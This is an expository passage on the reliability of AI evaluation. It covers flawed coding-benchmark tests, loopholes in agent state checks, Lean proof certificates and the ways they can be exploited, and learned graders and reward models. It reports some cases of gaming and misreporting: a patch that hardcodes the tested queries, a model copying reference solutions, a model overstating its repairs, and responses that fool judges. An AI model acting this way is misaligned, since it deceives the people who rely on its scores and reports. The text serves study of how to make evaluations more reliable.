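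Later scores suggest that something like this is common. According to *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of AI programming, Claude Fable 5 has scored 95.0% on SWE-bench Verified, which means that it failed about 25 tasks. Even if all of those were among the 82 that OpenAI judged faulty, the model must have passed at least 57 of the faulty tasks, which were supposed to be extremely difficult or impossible. It may have memorized details of the solutions or become good at predicting what the hidden tests require. OpenAI's auditors may also have been too harsh. The score alone is not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

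OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as the replacement. Scale AI's paper *SWE-Bench Pro* had described every task as checked by people and supplied with enough context to be solvable. In July 2026 OpenAI withdrew the recommendation after a second audit, reported in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents and a researcher then confirmed 200 of them as broken (27.4% of the benchmark), while a separate review by engineers put the number at 249 (34.1%).

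Most of the defects that make a task "broken" cause correct code to fail, because the tests are too strict or the instructions are missing or misleading. But the engineers found that for 9.4% of the benchmark, the main problem was that the tests checked too little, so an incomplete fix could pass. The agents put this at 4.1%, the largest difference between the two reviews. This fits the earlier pattern that missing tests are harder to notice than unfair ones.

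### Why stricter tests do not solve the problem

A test suite accepts a program only if the program passes every test, so adding a test never makes the suite accept more programs. The false-positive rate falls or stays the same, and the false-negative rate rises or stays the same. If every added test is valid, the suite rejects no additional correct programs. If some added tests are invalid, the suite can reject more correct programs along with more incorrect ones.

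Valid tests are hard to produce automatically. When Rajan had a model write tests to reject patches known to be wrong, 61.9% of the tests that ran to a clear result failed on the reference solution. Faults included a wrong import path and a check that contradicted the function's documentation. Running each new test on the reference solution catches these faults, but it doesn't catch tests that require the reference's incidental choices, because the reference necessarily passes them. The 53 over-strict tasks in *SWE-ABS* had tests of this kind.

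A new test can also do no harm but fail to block wrong patches. Rajan asked a language model whether the added tests blocked the wrong patches, then ran the tests to check its answers. Of the 61 "yes" answers that could be checked this way, 30 were wrong. In one configuration, the model reported that seven of eight vulnerable tasks were repaired, but running the tests confirmed only one.

Scale AI and Reflection AI tried a different remedy for SWE-Bench Pro, making the instructions match the tests. Under the rule adopted in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026), the instructions must state any behaviour that a hidden test checks, without giving away how to implement it. In one task, the instructions led two AI systems to report an application's name as "Sample.app", while the test required "Sample". The revised instructions state that the ".app" ending should be removed. This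 reduces false negatives without weakening the tests, but only because the benchmark's makers can change what the task asks for.

Twenty-three engineers spent 404 hours on the review. To check a repaired instruction, an engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the reference solution wrote a program from the new text, and the team kept the repair only if that program passed the hidden tests. The team repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and discarded 89. Of the repairs, 223 changed only supporting files, such as the scripts that run the tests, so these figures don't show that two-thirds of the tasks had led to wrong grades for models' work. The team repaired or discarded 141 tasks because of missing requirements. The engineers generally did not write new tests where the existing ones checked too little, and they discarded 33 such tasks.

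The team also blocked access to code-hosting sites. Before this, a frontier model had solved 351 tasks while copying reference solutions word for word from GitHub, and it still solved only 237 of them once GitHub was blocked. A copied solution may be correct and should then pass the tests, but it isn't evidence that the model can solve the task.

Claude Opus 5 passes 99.4% of the 642 remaining tasks. It could not score this high if many of the tests still rejected good solutions, unless it could guess their hidden requirements. The score is much weaker evidence about false positives. Rajan used Claude Sonnet 5.5 to attack 100 of the repaired tasks and found wrong patches that passed the tests on 23 of them. One patch was supposed to rewrite search queries in general, but contained only a table of the 16 queries in the tests.

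### Checking the state that an agent leaves behind

When an agent books flights, edits records or changes settings, the grader usually checks the final state of a database, website or computer. Like any test, this check covers only what somebody decided to inspect.

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) say in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* that a good check must accept every end state a successful agent could reach. It must also look at things the agent should have left alone, and it must require an end state complicated enough that an agent can't reach it by accident.

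τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks, broke the last of these conditions. In 38% of its airline tasks, the customer asks for something that the rules forbid, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. The correct outcome is an unchanged database. An agent that does nothing at all also leaves the database unchanged, so it passes all of these tasks and scores 38%, which is more than the 35% of an agent based on GPT-4o. No inspection of the database could separate the agent that knew the rules from the one that did nothing. The grader would have to examine something else, such as whether the agent explained the refusal to the customer.

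Sometimes a grader checks for evidence that a failed attempt can also produce. CVE-Bench tests whether agents can break into websites, and one method of attack makes the database pause and then measures the delay. The grader searched the database's log for the command that causes the pause, so an agent could pass by putting the command anywhere in a query, even where it never ran. Zhu and colleagues found that this flaw raised measured performance by 32.5 percentage points.

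A check that covers only the intended change misses harmful side effects. *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (2026) cites a report by someone who had read the source code of the graders for WorkArena, a benchmark of office tasks. According to the report, the grader for a task that involves deleting a record would also accept an agent that deleted unrelated records.

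Other state checks ignore part of the output. Rajan tested graders for scientific tasks by corrupting correct results in known ways and submitting them. Of 40 graders, 35 rejected every clearly wrong result. One of the other five checked only the number of rows and the lowest value in each table, so it accepted tables in which Rajan had replaced the locations of the best solutions with "not a number".

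State checks also reject good work. OSWorld tests whether agents can operate a computer, and its graders find information on live websites by its position in the page. Zhu and colleagues found that changes to the websites had broken 13 of the 46 tasks that use the Chrome browser, which lowered one leading agent's score on that part by 28 percentage points. *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes* also cites an audit that sampled 150 failing grades, and no passing ones, from five computer-use benchmarks and found that 15.3% of them were mistaken.

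### Whether anyone would use the code

A patch can do everything the task requires and still be unwelcome, because a project also needs code that people can read, document and maintain. Tests seldom measure these qualities.

In August 2025 METR's *Research Update* compared tests with a full review on 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. An agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the developers' tests in 38% of its attempts. METR's staff then reviewed one attempt on each of 15 tasks, and none was ready for the project to adopt. Four of the 15 had passed the tests, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting or similar faults, and one had a fault in its main functionality. The reviewers estimated that fixing these four would take a person an average of 26 minutes each. The tasks had originally taken developers 1.3 hours on average,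 so the agent's work was useful even though it was unfinished.

That study was small, and METR's own staff had judged the patches. For the follow-up in March 2026, METR recruited four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified. They reviewed 296 patches by five AI models without knowing whether a person or a model had written them, and decided whether they would accept each one.

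The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the reference patches, which the projects had adopted years earlier, and accepted only 68% of them. Standards may have risen since then, or reviewers may differ in what they accept. It would be unfair to expect AI patches to reach 100%, so METR divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68. After this adjustment, about half of the AI patches that passed the tests would still not have been accepted. On average, the models' maintainer scores were 24 percentage points lower than their test scores.

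The maintainers rejected some patches because they did not solve the reported problem or broke other code, so the passing test results were false positives. Other rejected patches worked but were wordy or ignored the project's conventions. For these, the tests correctly showed that the code worked but did not measure its quality. The improvement from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was mostly in this second kind of fault.

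The tasks also limit what a score can show. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, about 90% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified are fixes an experienced engineer could finish in under an hour. A high score on such tasks is weak evidence about larger projects, where design and maintenance matter more.

METR doesn't interpret its results as a limit on what AI can do. The newest model in the 2026 study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and several stronger ones have appeared since. The agents also had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human developer can usually revise a patch after the first review. METR expects that better instructions would fix many of the faults the maintainers found.

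## What does a machine-checked proof or certificate establish?

A certificate is evidence that a program can check without trusting its supplier, even if the supplier is a model trying to deceive the user. Machine-checked proofs are the most general certificates in use, and in 2026 they confirmed AI solutions to some of the most famous problems in mathematics. Each proof establishes exactly its formal statement, so most of the remaining doubt is about whether that statement means what people think it means.

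### Answers that are easy to check

Suppose a model reports that 8,051 is not prime because it equals 83 × 97. Finding the factors takes some searching, but a grader can check them with a single multiplication. Many logic puzzles work the same way. If a model claims that the conditions "x or y", "not x or z" and "not y or not z" can all hold at once, it can give x true, y false and z true as evidence, and the grader only has to substitute these values. With thousands of variables, the search may take years, but the grader still needs only one pass through the conditions.

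A certificate supports only one claim. The equation 8,051 = 83 × 97 shows that 8,051 is not prime, but it doesn't show that 83 and 97 are. Values that satisfy a set of conditions show that the conditions are compatible, but the conditions may be compatible even if the model finds no such values. To certify that they conflict, a program can record a chain of deductions that ends in a contradiction, though this record can be enormous. One that Marijn Heule and colleagues produced in 2016 was about 200 terabytes.

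Some checks use random numbers and have a small, known risk of error. The classic example is a test of matrix multiplication that Rūsiņš Freivalds published in the 1970s. Multiplying two 1,000 × 1,000 matrices A and B in the ordinary way takes a billion multiplications. If a model outputs C as the product, the grader can pick a random vector r, whose entries are each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and compare A(Br) with Cr. This takes about three million multiplications. If C is the true product, the two always agree.

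For example, suppose A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has rows (1, 0) and (1, 1). The true product has rows (3, 2) and (7, 4), but the model gives (3, 2) and (7, 5). With r = (0, 1), the grader gets (2, 4) on one side and (2, 5) on the other, so it rejects the answer. With r = (1, 0), it gets (3, 7) on both sides and misses the error. Two of the four possible vectors expose the error.

In one round, the grader's chance of missing an error is at most one half. Let D = AB − C. If the model's answer is wrong, D has a non-zero entry d in some row i and column j, and the grader misses the error only if every entry of Dr is zero. Suppose the grader has chosen every entry of r except the j-th. Switching the j-th entry from 0 to 1 changes the i-th entry of Dr by d, so at most one of the two choices can make the i-th entry zero. After k rounds with fresh vectors, the chance of accepting a wrong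 product is at most 2^−k, which is less than one in a million for 20 rounds.

This bound applies to every wrong product, however the model arrived at it, as long as the model can't predict the vectors. Unlike repeated calls to a language-model judge, the rounds are independent, because the grader draws a new vector each time. The argument assumes exact arithmetic. With rounded decimals, the grader needs a tolerance, which brings back the difficulties of numeric answer matching.

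A certifying algorithm supplies a certificate with every answer. For example, a program might try to divide a group of people into two teams with no two rivals on the same team. If it succeeds, the teams are the certificate. If no such division exists, the certificate can be a ring of an odd number of people in which each person is a rival of the next. Teams would have to alternate around the ring, which is impossible with an odd number. Both answers are easy to check, and a bug in the program can't lead the checker to accept a wrong one.

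In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (2024), Noga Amit, Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues similarly trained models to answer a question and then try to prove to a checking program that the answer is right. One task was finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers. For 84 and 30 the answer is 6, and the pair −1 and 3 can serve as the proof, because −1 × 84 + 3 × 30 = 6. The checker can confirm by division that 6 divides both numbers. Any number that divides both must also divide this sum, so no common divisor is larger than 6.

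In this arrangement, the checker is sound for every input, whereas the model is skilled only on average, over inputs like those it trained on. When the model fails, the user gets no certified answer, which is better than a wrong one. The main limitation is that someone must first know how to prove the relevant kind of claim to a program. Few everyday requests meet this condition, and some properties of programs have no set of certificates that covers every case, as a later section explains.

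### How Lean checks a proof

In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) describes a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Lean does this by treating a statement as a data type and a proof as an object of that type. For example, a proof that the sum of two even numbers is even is in effect a function. It takes two numbers, 2m and 2n, with m and n as evidence that they are even, and returns m + n as evidence that their sum is even. Lean's kernel checks that the function returns evidence of the required type, which here means that 2m + 2n = 2(m + n).

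People and models seldom write these objects directly. They use tactics, which are programs that search for parts of a proof. A tactic doesn't have to be well written, and a model can even produce it, because the kernel checks its output. Trust in a proof therefore depends on the kernel, the axioms, the surrounding software and the wording of the theorem.

Kernels are small, but they still have bugs. Breitner (2026) recalls in *Riemann con leche* that discoveries of bugs in Lean's kernel and other checkers spiked briefly in 2026, as AI models became very good at finding them. The standard protection is to export the proof and run it through several independently written checkers, since a bug in one is unlikely to appear in all. This would not help if Lean's logic itself were flawed. Breitner therefore wrote con-leche, a checker with a formal proof, assuming ordinary set theory, that it accepts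 nothing false.

The axioms are the statements Lean accepts without proof. Most Lean mathematics relies on three: that equivalent statements count as equal, that one can choose an element from any non-empty collection, and that objects linked by a relation become equal when they are grouped by it. But anyone can declare another axiom, including the theorem that needs proving, and the kernel will accept a "proof" that cites it. `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for unfinished proofs, has the same effect.

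The surrounding software includes the compiler, the stored mathematical library and everything that reports whether a check succeeded. Lean files can run code while they compile, so a hostile file could interfere with this software. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* distinguishes honest proof attempts, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which may exploit bugs. It treats unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious as a precaution.

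Breitner has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being told to. That is somewhat reassuring, but a model can benefit from a bug without looking for one, as happened in a 2025 case.

*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes three invalid proofs by DeepSeek-Prover-V2 that Lean appeared to accept. The proofs used `apply?`, a tactic that searches Lean's library for a useful theorem. If the search fails, the tactic leaves a placeholder, and Lean normally warns the user. In versions before 4.20.0, an unrelated error could stop Lean before it issued the warning or sent the theorem to the kernel. In one proof, the model had to show that a × b ≤ n. It rewrote this inequality in terms of infinite cardinal numbers and called `apply?` on the result, so the placeholder covered the whole problem. The kernel never checked this proof,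 so the false acceptance was not a kernel error.

### When the formal statement is wrong

A kernel cannot detect that a theorem is misstated. *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on mathematician Kevin Buzzard's Xena blog, gives a Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem. The usual theorem is that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. The Lean version is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, yet it looks right and compiles.

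In a paper for the machine learning conference ICML 2026, Ammanamanchi and colleagues audited five widely used benchmarks for AI systems that write Lean proofs. They report 4,833 findings, 398 of which come with their own certificate, such as a counterexample. These totals are not error rates, because most of the findings are warnings about risky patterns, such as dividing by something that might be zero, and the researchers counted different versions of the same benchmark separately. Half of the 398 certified findings are axioms or placeholders in one benchmark, ProverBench.

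Some statements were false because they left out a hypothesis. One competition problem is to prove that the pairs formed from 997 points in the plane have at least 1,991 different midpoints. An early Lean version in the benchmark CombiBench did not require the points to be distinct. If all 997 are in the same place, there is only one midpoint, so no valid proof can exist.

A theorem is vacuous if nothing can satisfy its hypotheses, and it is then true whatever it concludes. Another early CombiBench problem concerned an infinite repeating word whose shortest period is N. The Lean version expressed "shortest" by requiring that the word not repeat with any period smaller than N. But 0 is smaller than N, and every word stays the same when shifted by 0 places. No word meets the requirement, so a model could prove the theorem in a few lines without any combinatorics.

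Lean's arithmetic causes subtler errors. Every function in Lean must return a value for every input, and since the natural numbers contain no −1, the library sets 2 − 3 to 0. A problem in the benchmark FormalMath claims that the set M of numbers a² + 1 is part of the set N of numbers b² − 4b + 5, where a and b are positive whole numbers. This is true in ordinary arithmetic, where M = {2, 5, 10, …} and N = {1, 2, 5, 10, …}. In Lean, b² − 4b is 0 for b = 1, 2 and 3, so the formula gives 5 each time, and N becomes {5, 10, 17, …}. The claim is then false, because 2 is in M but not in N.

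A false statement wastes effort and lowers scores, but it can't lead to a false certificate, because a sound kernel accepts no proof of it. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 unprovable statements, and two models that had solved none of them then solved three and two, respectively. Statements that are too weak are more dangerous because they can be proved. Nobody had noticed that one version of a problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős was easier than the one he intended until Harmonic's system Aristotle found a trivial proof of it.

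Experts can also misjudge whether a hypothesis matters. Ammanamanchi and colleagues list the Lean version of a textbook exercise on linear maps as defective because it omits the assumption that a space is finite-dimensional, which they call essential. But the result also holds in infinite dimensions given the axiom of choice, which is one of Lean's three standard axioms.

Sometimes a Lean proof is correct but doesn't prove the theorem people care about. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. According to the Xena post, the code for around 38 of 290 theorems doesn't state the paper's main result. One paper proves a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its Lean file proves only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed that the Lean code proves more than it does, but a reader who sees "comes with Lean code" could easily assume that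 the main result has been machine-checked.

A proof can also be complete but conditional. *The LeBrun–Salamon Conjecture Is True in Dimensions up to 56* (Daura Serrano, Gohr and colleagues, 2026) comes with a Lean proof that assumes up to 17 results from the literature as explicit hypotheses. Lean certifies that the conclusion follows from these results, and readers who trust the literature can accept the conclusion. Because the hypotheses appear in the statement, anyone can see what remains to be checked.

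### Catching bad statements and fake proofs

The easiest precaution is to run `#print axioms`, which lists every axiom that a theorem depends on, directly or through other theorems. The list shows extra axioms, leftover placeholders, and any use of `native_decide`. This shortcut runs compiled code instead of having the kernel do the calculation, which means trusting the whole compiler.

Comparator is a more thorough tool. A person, or a source the user trusts, writes the intended statement in a separate file. Comparator checks that the submitted theorem matches that statement exactly, that it uses only permitted axioms, and that the kernel accepts the proof. The Lean Language Reference recommends it whenever a proof may be malicious. Comparator prevents a model from swapping the theorem for an easier one, but someone still has to state the theorem correctly in the separate file.

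Programs can catch some errors in the statement being proved. *Beyond LLM Judge* (Mei and Douglas, 2026) describes a vacuity check that replaces the conclusion of a finished proof with a meaningless one and tests whether the proof still works in Lean. If it does, the hypotheses probably contradict each other, since a contradiction implies anything. Mei and Douglas added this check after a language model approved a statement with contradictory hypotheses. A numerical check evaluates both sides of a claimed equation at sample points, which exposes a wrong sign but can miss an error that affects only a few isolated points.

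Mei and Douglas combined these checks with language-model judges and tried them on 471 formal statements, 289 of them wrong.

| | Combined checks | GPT-5.5 alone |
|---|---|---|
| Statements accepted | 105 | 178 |
| Accepted statements that were wrong | 5 (4.8%) | 28 (15.7%) |
| Right statements rejected | 45.1% | 17.6% |

GPT-5.5 alone scores higher than the combined checks on the discrimination index J, at 0.73 against 0.53. But a library of theorems needs high precision, and the combined checks let through far fewer errors. The statements came from the researchers' own project and included errors they had planted, which may make the method look better than it is. The gap was narrower on ProofNet, a set of undergraduate problems with labels from other researchers, where 9.2% of the statements accepted by the combined checks were wrong, compared with 14.8% for GPT-5.5 alone.

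Language models are improving as judges of formal statements, though in different ways. *ProofVMM* (Mickus and Petkevičius, 2026) cites a test in which 17.9% of the results that Gemini 3.8 Flash called formalised were weaker than the originals. GPT-6 Sol made no such errors but recognised only 52.4% of the results that really were formalised. An acceptance from GPT-6 Sol therefore seems to be strong evidence that a result was formalised, but its rejections leave people with many results to check.

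### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, posed in 1859, concerns the zeros of the zeta function, which govern how the prime numbers are distributed. On November 20, 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of it found with Anthropic's model Claude. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026) reports that the release consisted of a four-page note and a Lean archive of 175,187 files and about 17.4 million lines. The note did not contain the proof, so there was no text for a referee to read.

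The Lean and Mathlib communities certified both the statement and the proof the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). (Mathlib is Lean's main, expert-reviewed library of mathematics.) They used the four questions from Buzzard's post: whether the formal statement is the right one, whether the code compiles, whether it proves that statement, and whether the proof is valid. Dozens of people had compiled the archive and obtained the same exported proof. The final checks ran on this export, which contains no executable code, so nothing hidden in the archive could interfere with them.

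Sutherland (2026) and Rubinstein (2026) published their own checks in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* and *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, respectively. Together, the three groups checked for each of the main ways such a proof could fail.

| Possible failure | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The theorem is not the Riemann hypothesis | Two programs compared it with Mathlib's statement | Same statement |
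| The proof assumes something extra | Lean listed its axioms | Only the three standard ones |
| Someone altered the library | Sutherland compared 8,322 compiled Mathlib files with the official copies | Identical |
| Lean stored a theorem without checking it | The kernel checked all 175,187 modules again | All accepted |
| The kernel has a bug | Independently written checkers examined the exported proof | All accepted |
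| Lean's logic has a flaw | Two checkers with soundness proofs of their own examined it | Both accepted |

Rubinstein and Sutherland both ran their checks with the help of Claude Code, which is made by the company whose model found the proof. This is less of a concern because the checkers are ordinary programs whose results don't depend on who runs them, and both mathematicians published files that others can use to repeat the checks.

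Five days after the release, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. Rubinstein found that the shorter version passed Lean's kernel and five other checkers. The theorems had the same wording as before, so nobody had to reconsider what they meant.

J. L. Nielsen's manuscript *The invalidity of Alpöge's proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* objected to the original proof. Many steps in the archive mention a geometric condition, but the code defines it as `True`, so everything satisfies it. Nielsen concluded that the archive proves only the tautology that the Riemann hypothesis equals itself.

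For *Does a Trivially True Predicate Invalidate a Kernel-Checked Proof?*, Schiller (2026) compiled the archive in 52 hours and traced the 1,478,219 definitions and theorems that the final result depends on. The condition is among them, and it is always true, as Nielsen had written. But Nielsen's conclusion does not follow, because a step that establishes "if the geometric condition holds, then P" proves P outright when the condition always holds. If the condition could never hold, the step would not show whether P is true, as in the vacuous theorem about repeating words.

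The empty geometric condition doesn't undermine the final theorem, which has no hypotheses and doesn't mention the condition. It would matter if the theorem's statement used it. For example, a theorem that every zero is "well placed" would be worthless if the code defined "well placed" as `True`. Mickus and Petkevičius say more generally that an auditor has to read the statement and all the definitions it uses, but can ignore strange lemmas inside a complete proof. Their example is a lemma that the logarithm of x/x is 0, which in Lean holds even for x = 0 because the library sets both 0/0 and the logarithm of 0 to 0.

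Nielsen also objected to other constructions inside the proof, such as equalities that hold by definition. Schiller traced only the geometric condition, but the same reasoning applies to these constructions. To refute the theorem, a critic would need to find a fault in its statement, an unjustified assumption or an error in the checking.

Nielsen's criticism identifies a real shortcoming in the archive's explanations, since its names suggest geometry that isn't there. A reader can know that the Riemann hypothesis is true but be unable to learn why from the archive. Rubinstein has posted a 265-page draft guide in the style of classical number theory, but it still assumes thirteen hypotheses.

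Judging whether the formal statement is faithful was unusually easy in this case. In Mathlib's version, if the zeta function is zero at a complex number s, and s is neither 1 nor one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is 1/2. A number theorist can compare this with a textbook in a minute. The zeta function has no value at 1 in ordinary mathematics, but Lean has to assign one, so the statement excludes 1 to keep that value from affecting the theorem.

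The statement also existed long before the proof, so neither Alpöge nor Claude could have adjusted its wording to make the problem easier. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes how the definition of the zeta function and the statement of the hypothesis were added to Mathlib. The same project used this theory to prove Dirichlet's theorem on primes in arithmetic progressions, a known result that would have been hard to prove if the definitions were seriously wrong.

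Other famous mathematical statements are much harder to read in Lean. The Xena post reports that stating the Hodge conjecture takes over 10,000 lines of definitions beyond Mathlib. The company Axiom proved the classification of finite simple groups in Lean in October 2026, and about 5,600 lines of an AI-written library define what that theorem means. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the definitions carefully, and he considers the proof's existence by far the strongest evidence that they are right.

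A successful proof is evidence that the definitions are correct, because a mistake in one would often make the theorem false. The theorem says that every finite simple group is on a certain list, so if the definition of one group were wrong, the real group would probably be missing from the list and no proof could exist. But a definition that is too broad would add extra groups to the list, making the theorem weaker and easier to prove, so a successful proof is weaker evidence against that kind of error.

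### Verified software

A proof can show, for example, that a program never reads outside its own memory, whatever its input. But most programs have no formal specification as concise as Mathlib's one-sentence statement of the Riemann hypothesis.

Suppose a model writes a function that withdraws money from a bank account, together with a proof that the balance falls by exactly the amount withdrawn and never drops below zero. A function that also emptied every other account would satisfy both properties, because they concern only one account. The missing requirements are easy to state once somebody has thought of them. A better specification would require that all other balances stay the same, and perhaps also that the bank keeps a record, that a repeated request doesn't withdraw the money twice, and that two simultaneous withdrawals can't spend the same funds.

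Even careful human teams have trouble getting specifications and assumptions right. Ammanamanchi and colleagues note that the developers of seL4, an operating system core with a famous correctness proof, had to revise their specifications extensively to match the intended behaviour. In 2017 Pedro Fonseca and colleagues found 16 bugs in three formally verified distributed systems. The bugs came from false assumptions, mostly at the interface between verified and unverified code, and none were in the proved protocols.

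AI makes proofs much easier to produce, so models now write many specifications as well. If the same model writes the program and the specification, one misunderstanding can affect both, and the proof will still succeed. If a separate author wrote the specification, the proof would often fail and expose the misunderstanding. Reading the specification is often still less work than reading the program, but this advantage shrinks as the specification grows.

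Most of the 2026 evidence on how often machine-assisted formal claims fall short comes from mathematics and algorithms. Mickus and Petkevičius audited an online campaign to prove in Lean that computers can multiply very large whole numbers in fewer steps than the best previously known method. The campaign's website marked five of the ten parts "Proved". Three of the five proved the full claim, including a correct definition of the machine that does the multiplying. The other two covered only particular numerical cases. In a separate session on an open part of the campaign, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash produced 21 theorems that Lean's kernel accepted, but none advanced the proof of the target.

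Mei and Douglas also ran their checks on 617 statements from six research-level formalisation projects. Experts reviewed the flagged statements and found 205 defects, counting flaws in the original text as well as in the translation. The projects are mathematical, so the figure is only a rough guide to software. The defect rate may well be higher for software, because a theorem usually has a published wording to compare with, whereas many of a program's requirements are known only to its users.

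For large applications, developers can prove selected properties and test the rest. Leangineering's *I built the RealWorld app in Lean 4* (2026) describes a complete blogging website written in Lean. The developer defines a correct implementation as any program that passes the two official test suites, and proves only a few properties. Lean rechecks those proofs at every build. For everything else, passing the tests provides the same evidence as it would for a website written in any other language. Proposals for provably safe AI also face the difficulty of writing a full specification, because they would need a formal definition of harm.

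## How reliable are learned predictors as graders?

A learned predictor predicts how people would judge an output. It can grade essays, advice and conversations, for which nobody can write an answer key or a test. But its score is a prediction, so it does not establish that the output is correct, good or safe. Today's predictors agree with people from slightly more often than chance to more than 90% of the time, depending on the task.

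### From word overlap to trained metrics

The first widely used scores for open-ended text involved no learning. BLEU, introduced in 2002 for machine translation, counts how many short word sequences in a translation also occur in a human reference translation. ROUGE, introduced in 2004 for summaries, mainly measures how much of the reference's wording a summary contains. Neither measures meaning. If the reference is "the drug is safe for children", "the drug is not safe for children" contains all six of its words, while "kids can take this medicine without risk" contains none.

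Newer translation metrics such as COMET and MetricX predict human ratings. Their developers take a pretrained language model and train it further on translations that people have annotated (*PEAR*, 2026). *Open Machine Translation for Esperanto* (2026) found that both metrics agreed with human judgements much better than BLEU, which counts matching words. For translations from Spanish into Esperanto, BLEU's agreement with human judgements was close to random.

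Trained metrics are still poor at judging a single text. *In the Blind* (2026) tested three of them on translations by 37 systems from WMT25, the 2025 round of a yearly translation competition. When comparing two individual translations, the metrics picked the one people preferred only 56% to 58% of the time.

A signal this weak can still rank whole systems. Suppose system A translates each of 500 paragraphs slightly better than system B. If a metric is right 57% of the time and its errors are independent, it has about a 99.9% chance of favouring A on most of the paragraphs. But it will still be wrong about any one paragraph 43% of the time. Reliability on whole systems also doesn't guarantee reliability on single segments, or the reverse. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, 2025) reports that large language models did well at scoring whole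 systems, while older metrics with a reference translation did better on single segments.

### Reward models, safety classifiers and judges

A reward model predicts which of two answers people would prefer. Its developers collect pairs of answers in which people have marked the one they prefer, then train a language model to give each answer a single score, r. In the usual method, the predicted probability that people prefer answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))). Equal scores give 50%, and if A scores 2 points higher than B, the probability is 88%.

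Training a reward model on human preferences determines only the difference between its scores for answers to the same question. A high score therefore means people would probably prefer the answer to the alternatives, which may all be wrong. The preferences are also not always entirely human. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) describes one reward model trained on more than 2.4 million preference pairs, some annotated by people and some produced by AI.

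*DualEval* (2026) tested two reward models on pairs of answers where people clearly preferred one. The public model picked the preferred answer in 57% of coding pairs and 71% of mathematics pairs, and the proprietary model did so in 74% and 88%. Pairs without a clear preference would presumably be harder. Questions of personal taste are also harder. In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), even the best model chose correctly less than 76% of the time when the right choice depended on the individual user. *HARVE* (2026) paired good answers with answers designed to exploit reward models' weaknesses. Eight open models scored the good answer higher in 68% to 84% of pairs on average, but one model did so in only 21% of pairs in one category.

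A safety classifier predicts whether people would label a text harmful. Some are trained for this purpose, and others are general language models with a definition of harm in their instructions. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a study by the research organisation RAND, compared general language models with Prometheus, an older model trained as a general-purpose grader of AI outputs. The models graded responses to harmful requests from the benchmark HarmBench. Three people had voted on whether each response carried out the request, giving a score from 0 to 3. The average error was 9.8% of the scale for GPT-4.1 and 34.6% for Prometheus.

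An average error of 9.8% could come from small disagreements about borderline responses or from complete misses on one response in ten, which would be much worse in a safety test. The error also depends heavily on the grading instructions. When a language model rewrote the rubric in more detail, GPT-4.1's error on the same benchmark rose to 43.6%.

A language model used as a judge is the most flexible kind of learned predictor, because a developer can change what it grades by changing its instructions. It can also write out its reasoning before giving a verdict.

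### How judges err

Language-model judges tend to accept too many wrong answers, though some learned graders reject far too many correct ones. Gupta and Joshi report measurements by Cai and colleagues on MATH-500, including those for the rule-based grader described earlier. They also cite a test of AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model for mathematics, on different data. The last column of the table gives the factor by which a pass multiplies the odds that an answer is correct.

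| Grader | False positives | False negatives | J | Effect of a pass on the odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule, MATH-500 | 0% | 10.4% | 0.90 | No errors seen among passes |
| Language model, MATH-500 | 33.6% | 16.2% | 0.50 | × 2.5 |
| AceMath-7B-RM | 2.0% | 39.2% | 0.59 | × 30 |

The two learned graders have similar values of J, but a pass from the reward model is far stronger evidence. The wrong answers used to test the reward model were artificially corrupted and may have been easier to spot, which may explain part of the difference.

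Some judges accept responses that contain no answer. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave judges a question, the reference answer and one of ten content-free responses. On questions from a mix of subjects, Llama 3 70B accepted these responses 66% of the time on average and GPT-4o 10% of the time, while OpenAI's o1 and Claude 4 stayed below 1%. Larger judges were not reliably better at rejecting them.

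A judge can agree closely with people on ordinary answers and still accept responses that have no content. Zhao and colleagues trained a judge on 20,000 extra examples of empty openings labelled as wrong, which brought its error rate on content-free responses close to zero. On 500 ordinary responses, its agreement with people had a Cohen's kappa of 0.90, where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. An earlier judge matched the new one's agreement with GPT-4o on ordinary responses, but it accepted some content-free responses more than 10% of the time on one benchmark.

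Learned graders are most useful for recovering correct answers that rules reject. Huang and colleagues tested several of them on answers that Hugging Face's Math-Verify had not accepted. About 17% of these answers were right. The best grader, a small model trained for this job, accepted 86% of the right answers, and 90% of the answers it accepted were right. A 7-billion-parameter model that had not been trained for grading accepted only about half of the right answers, and 84% of the answers it accepted were right.

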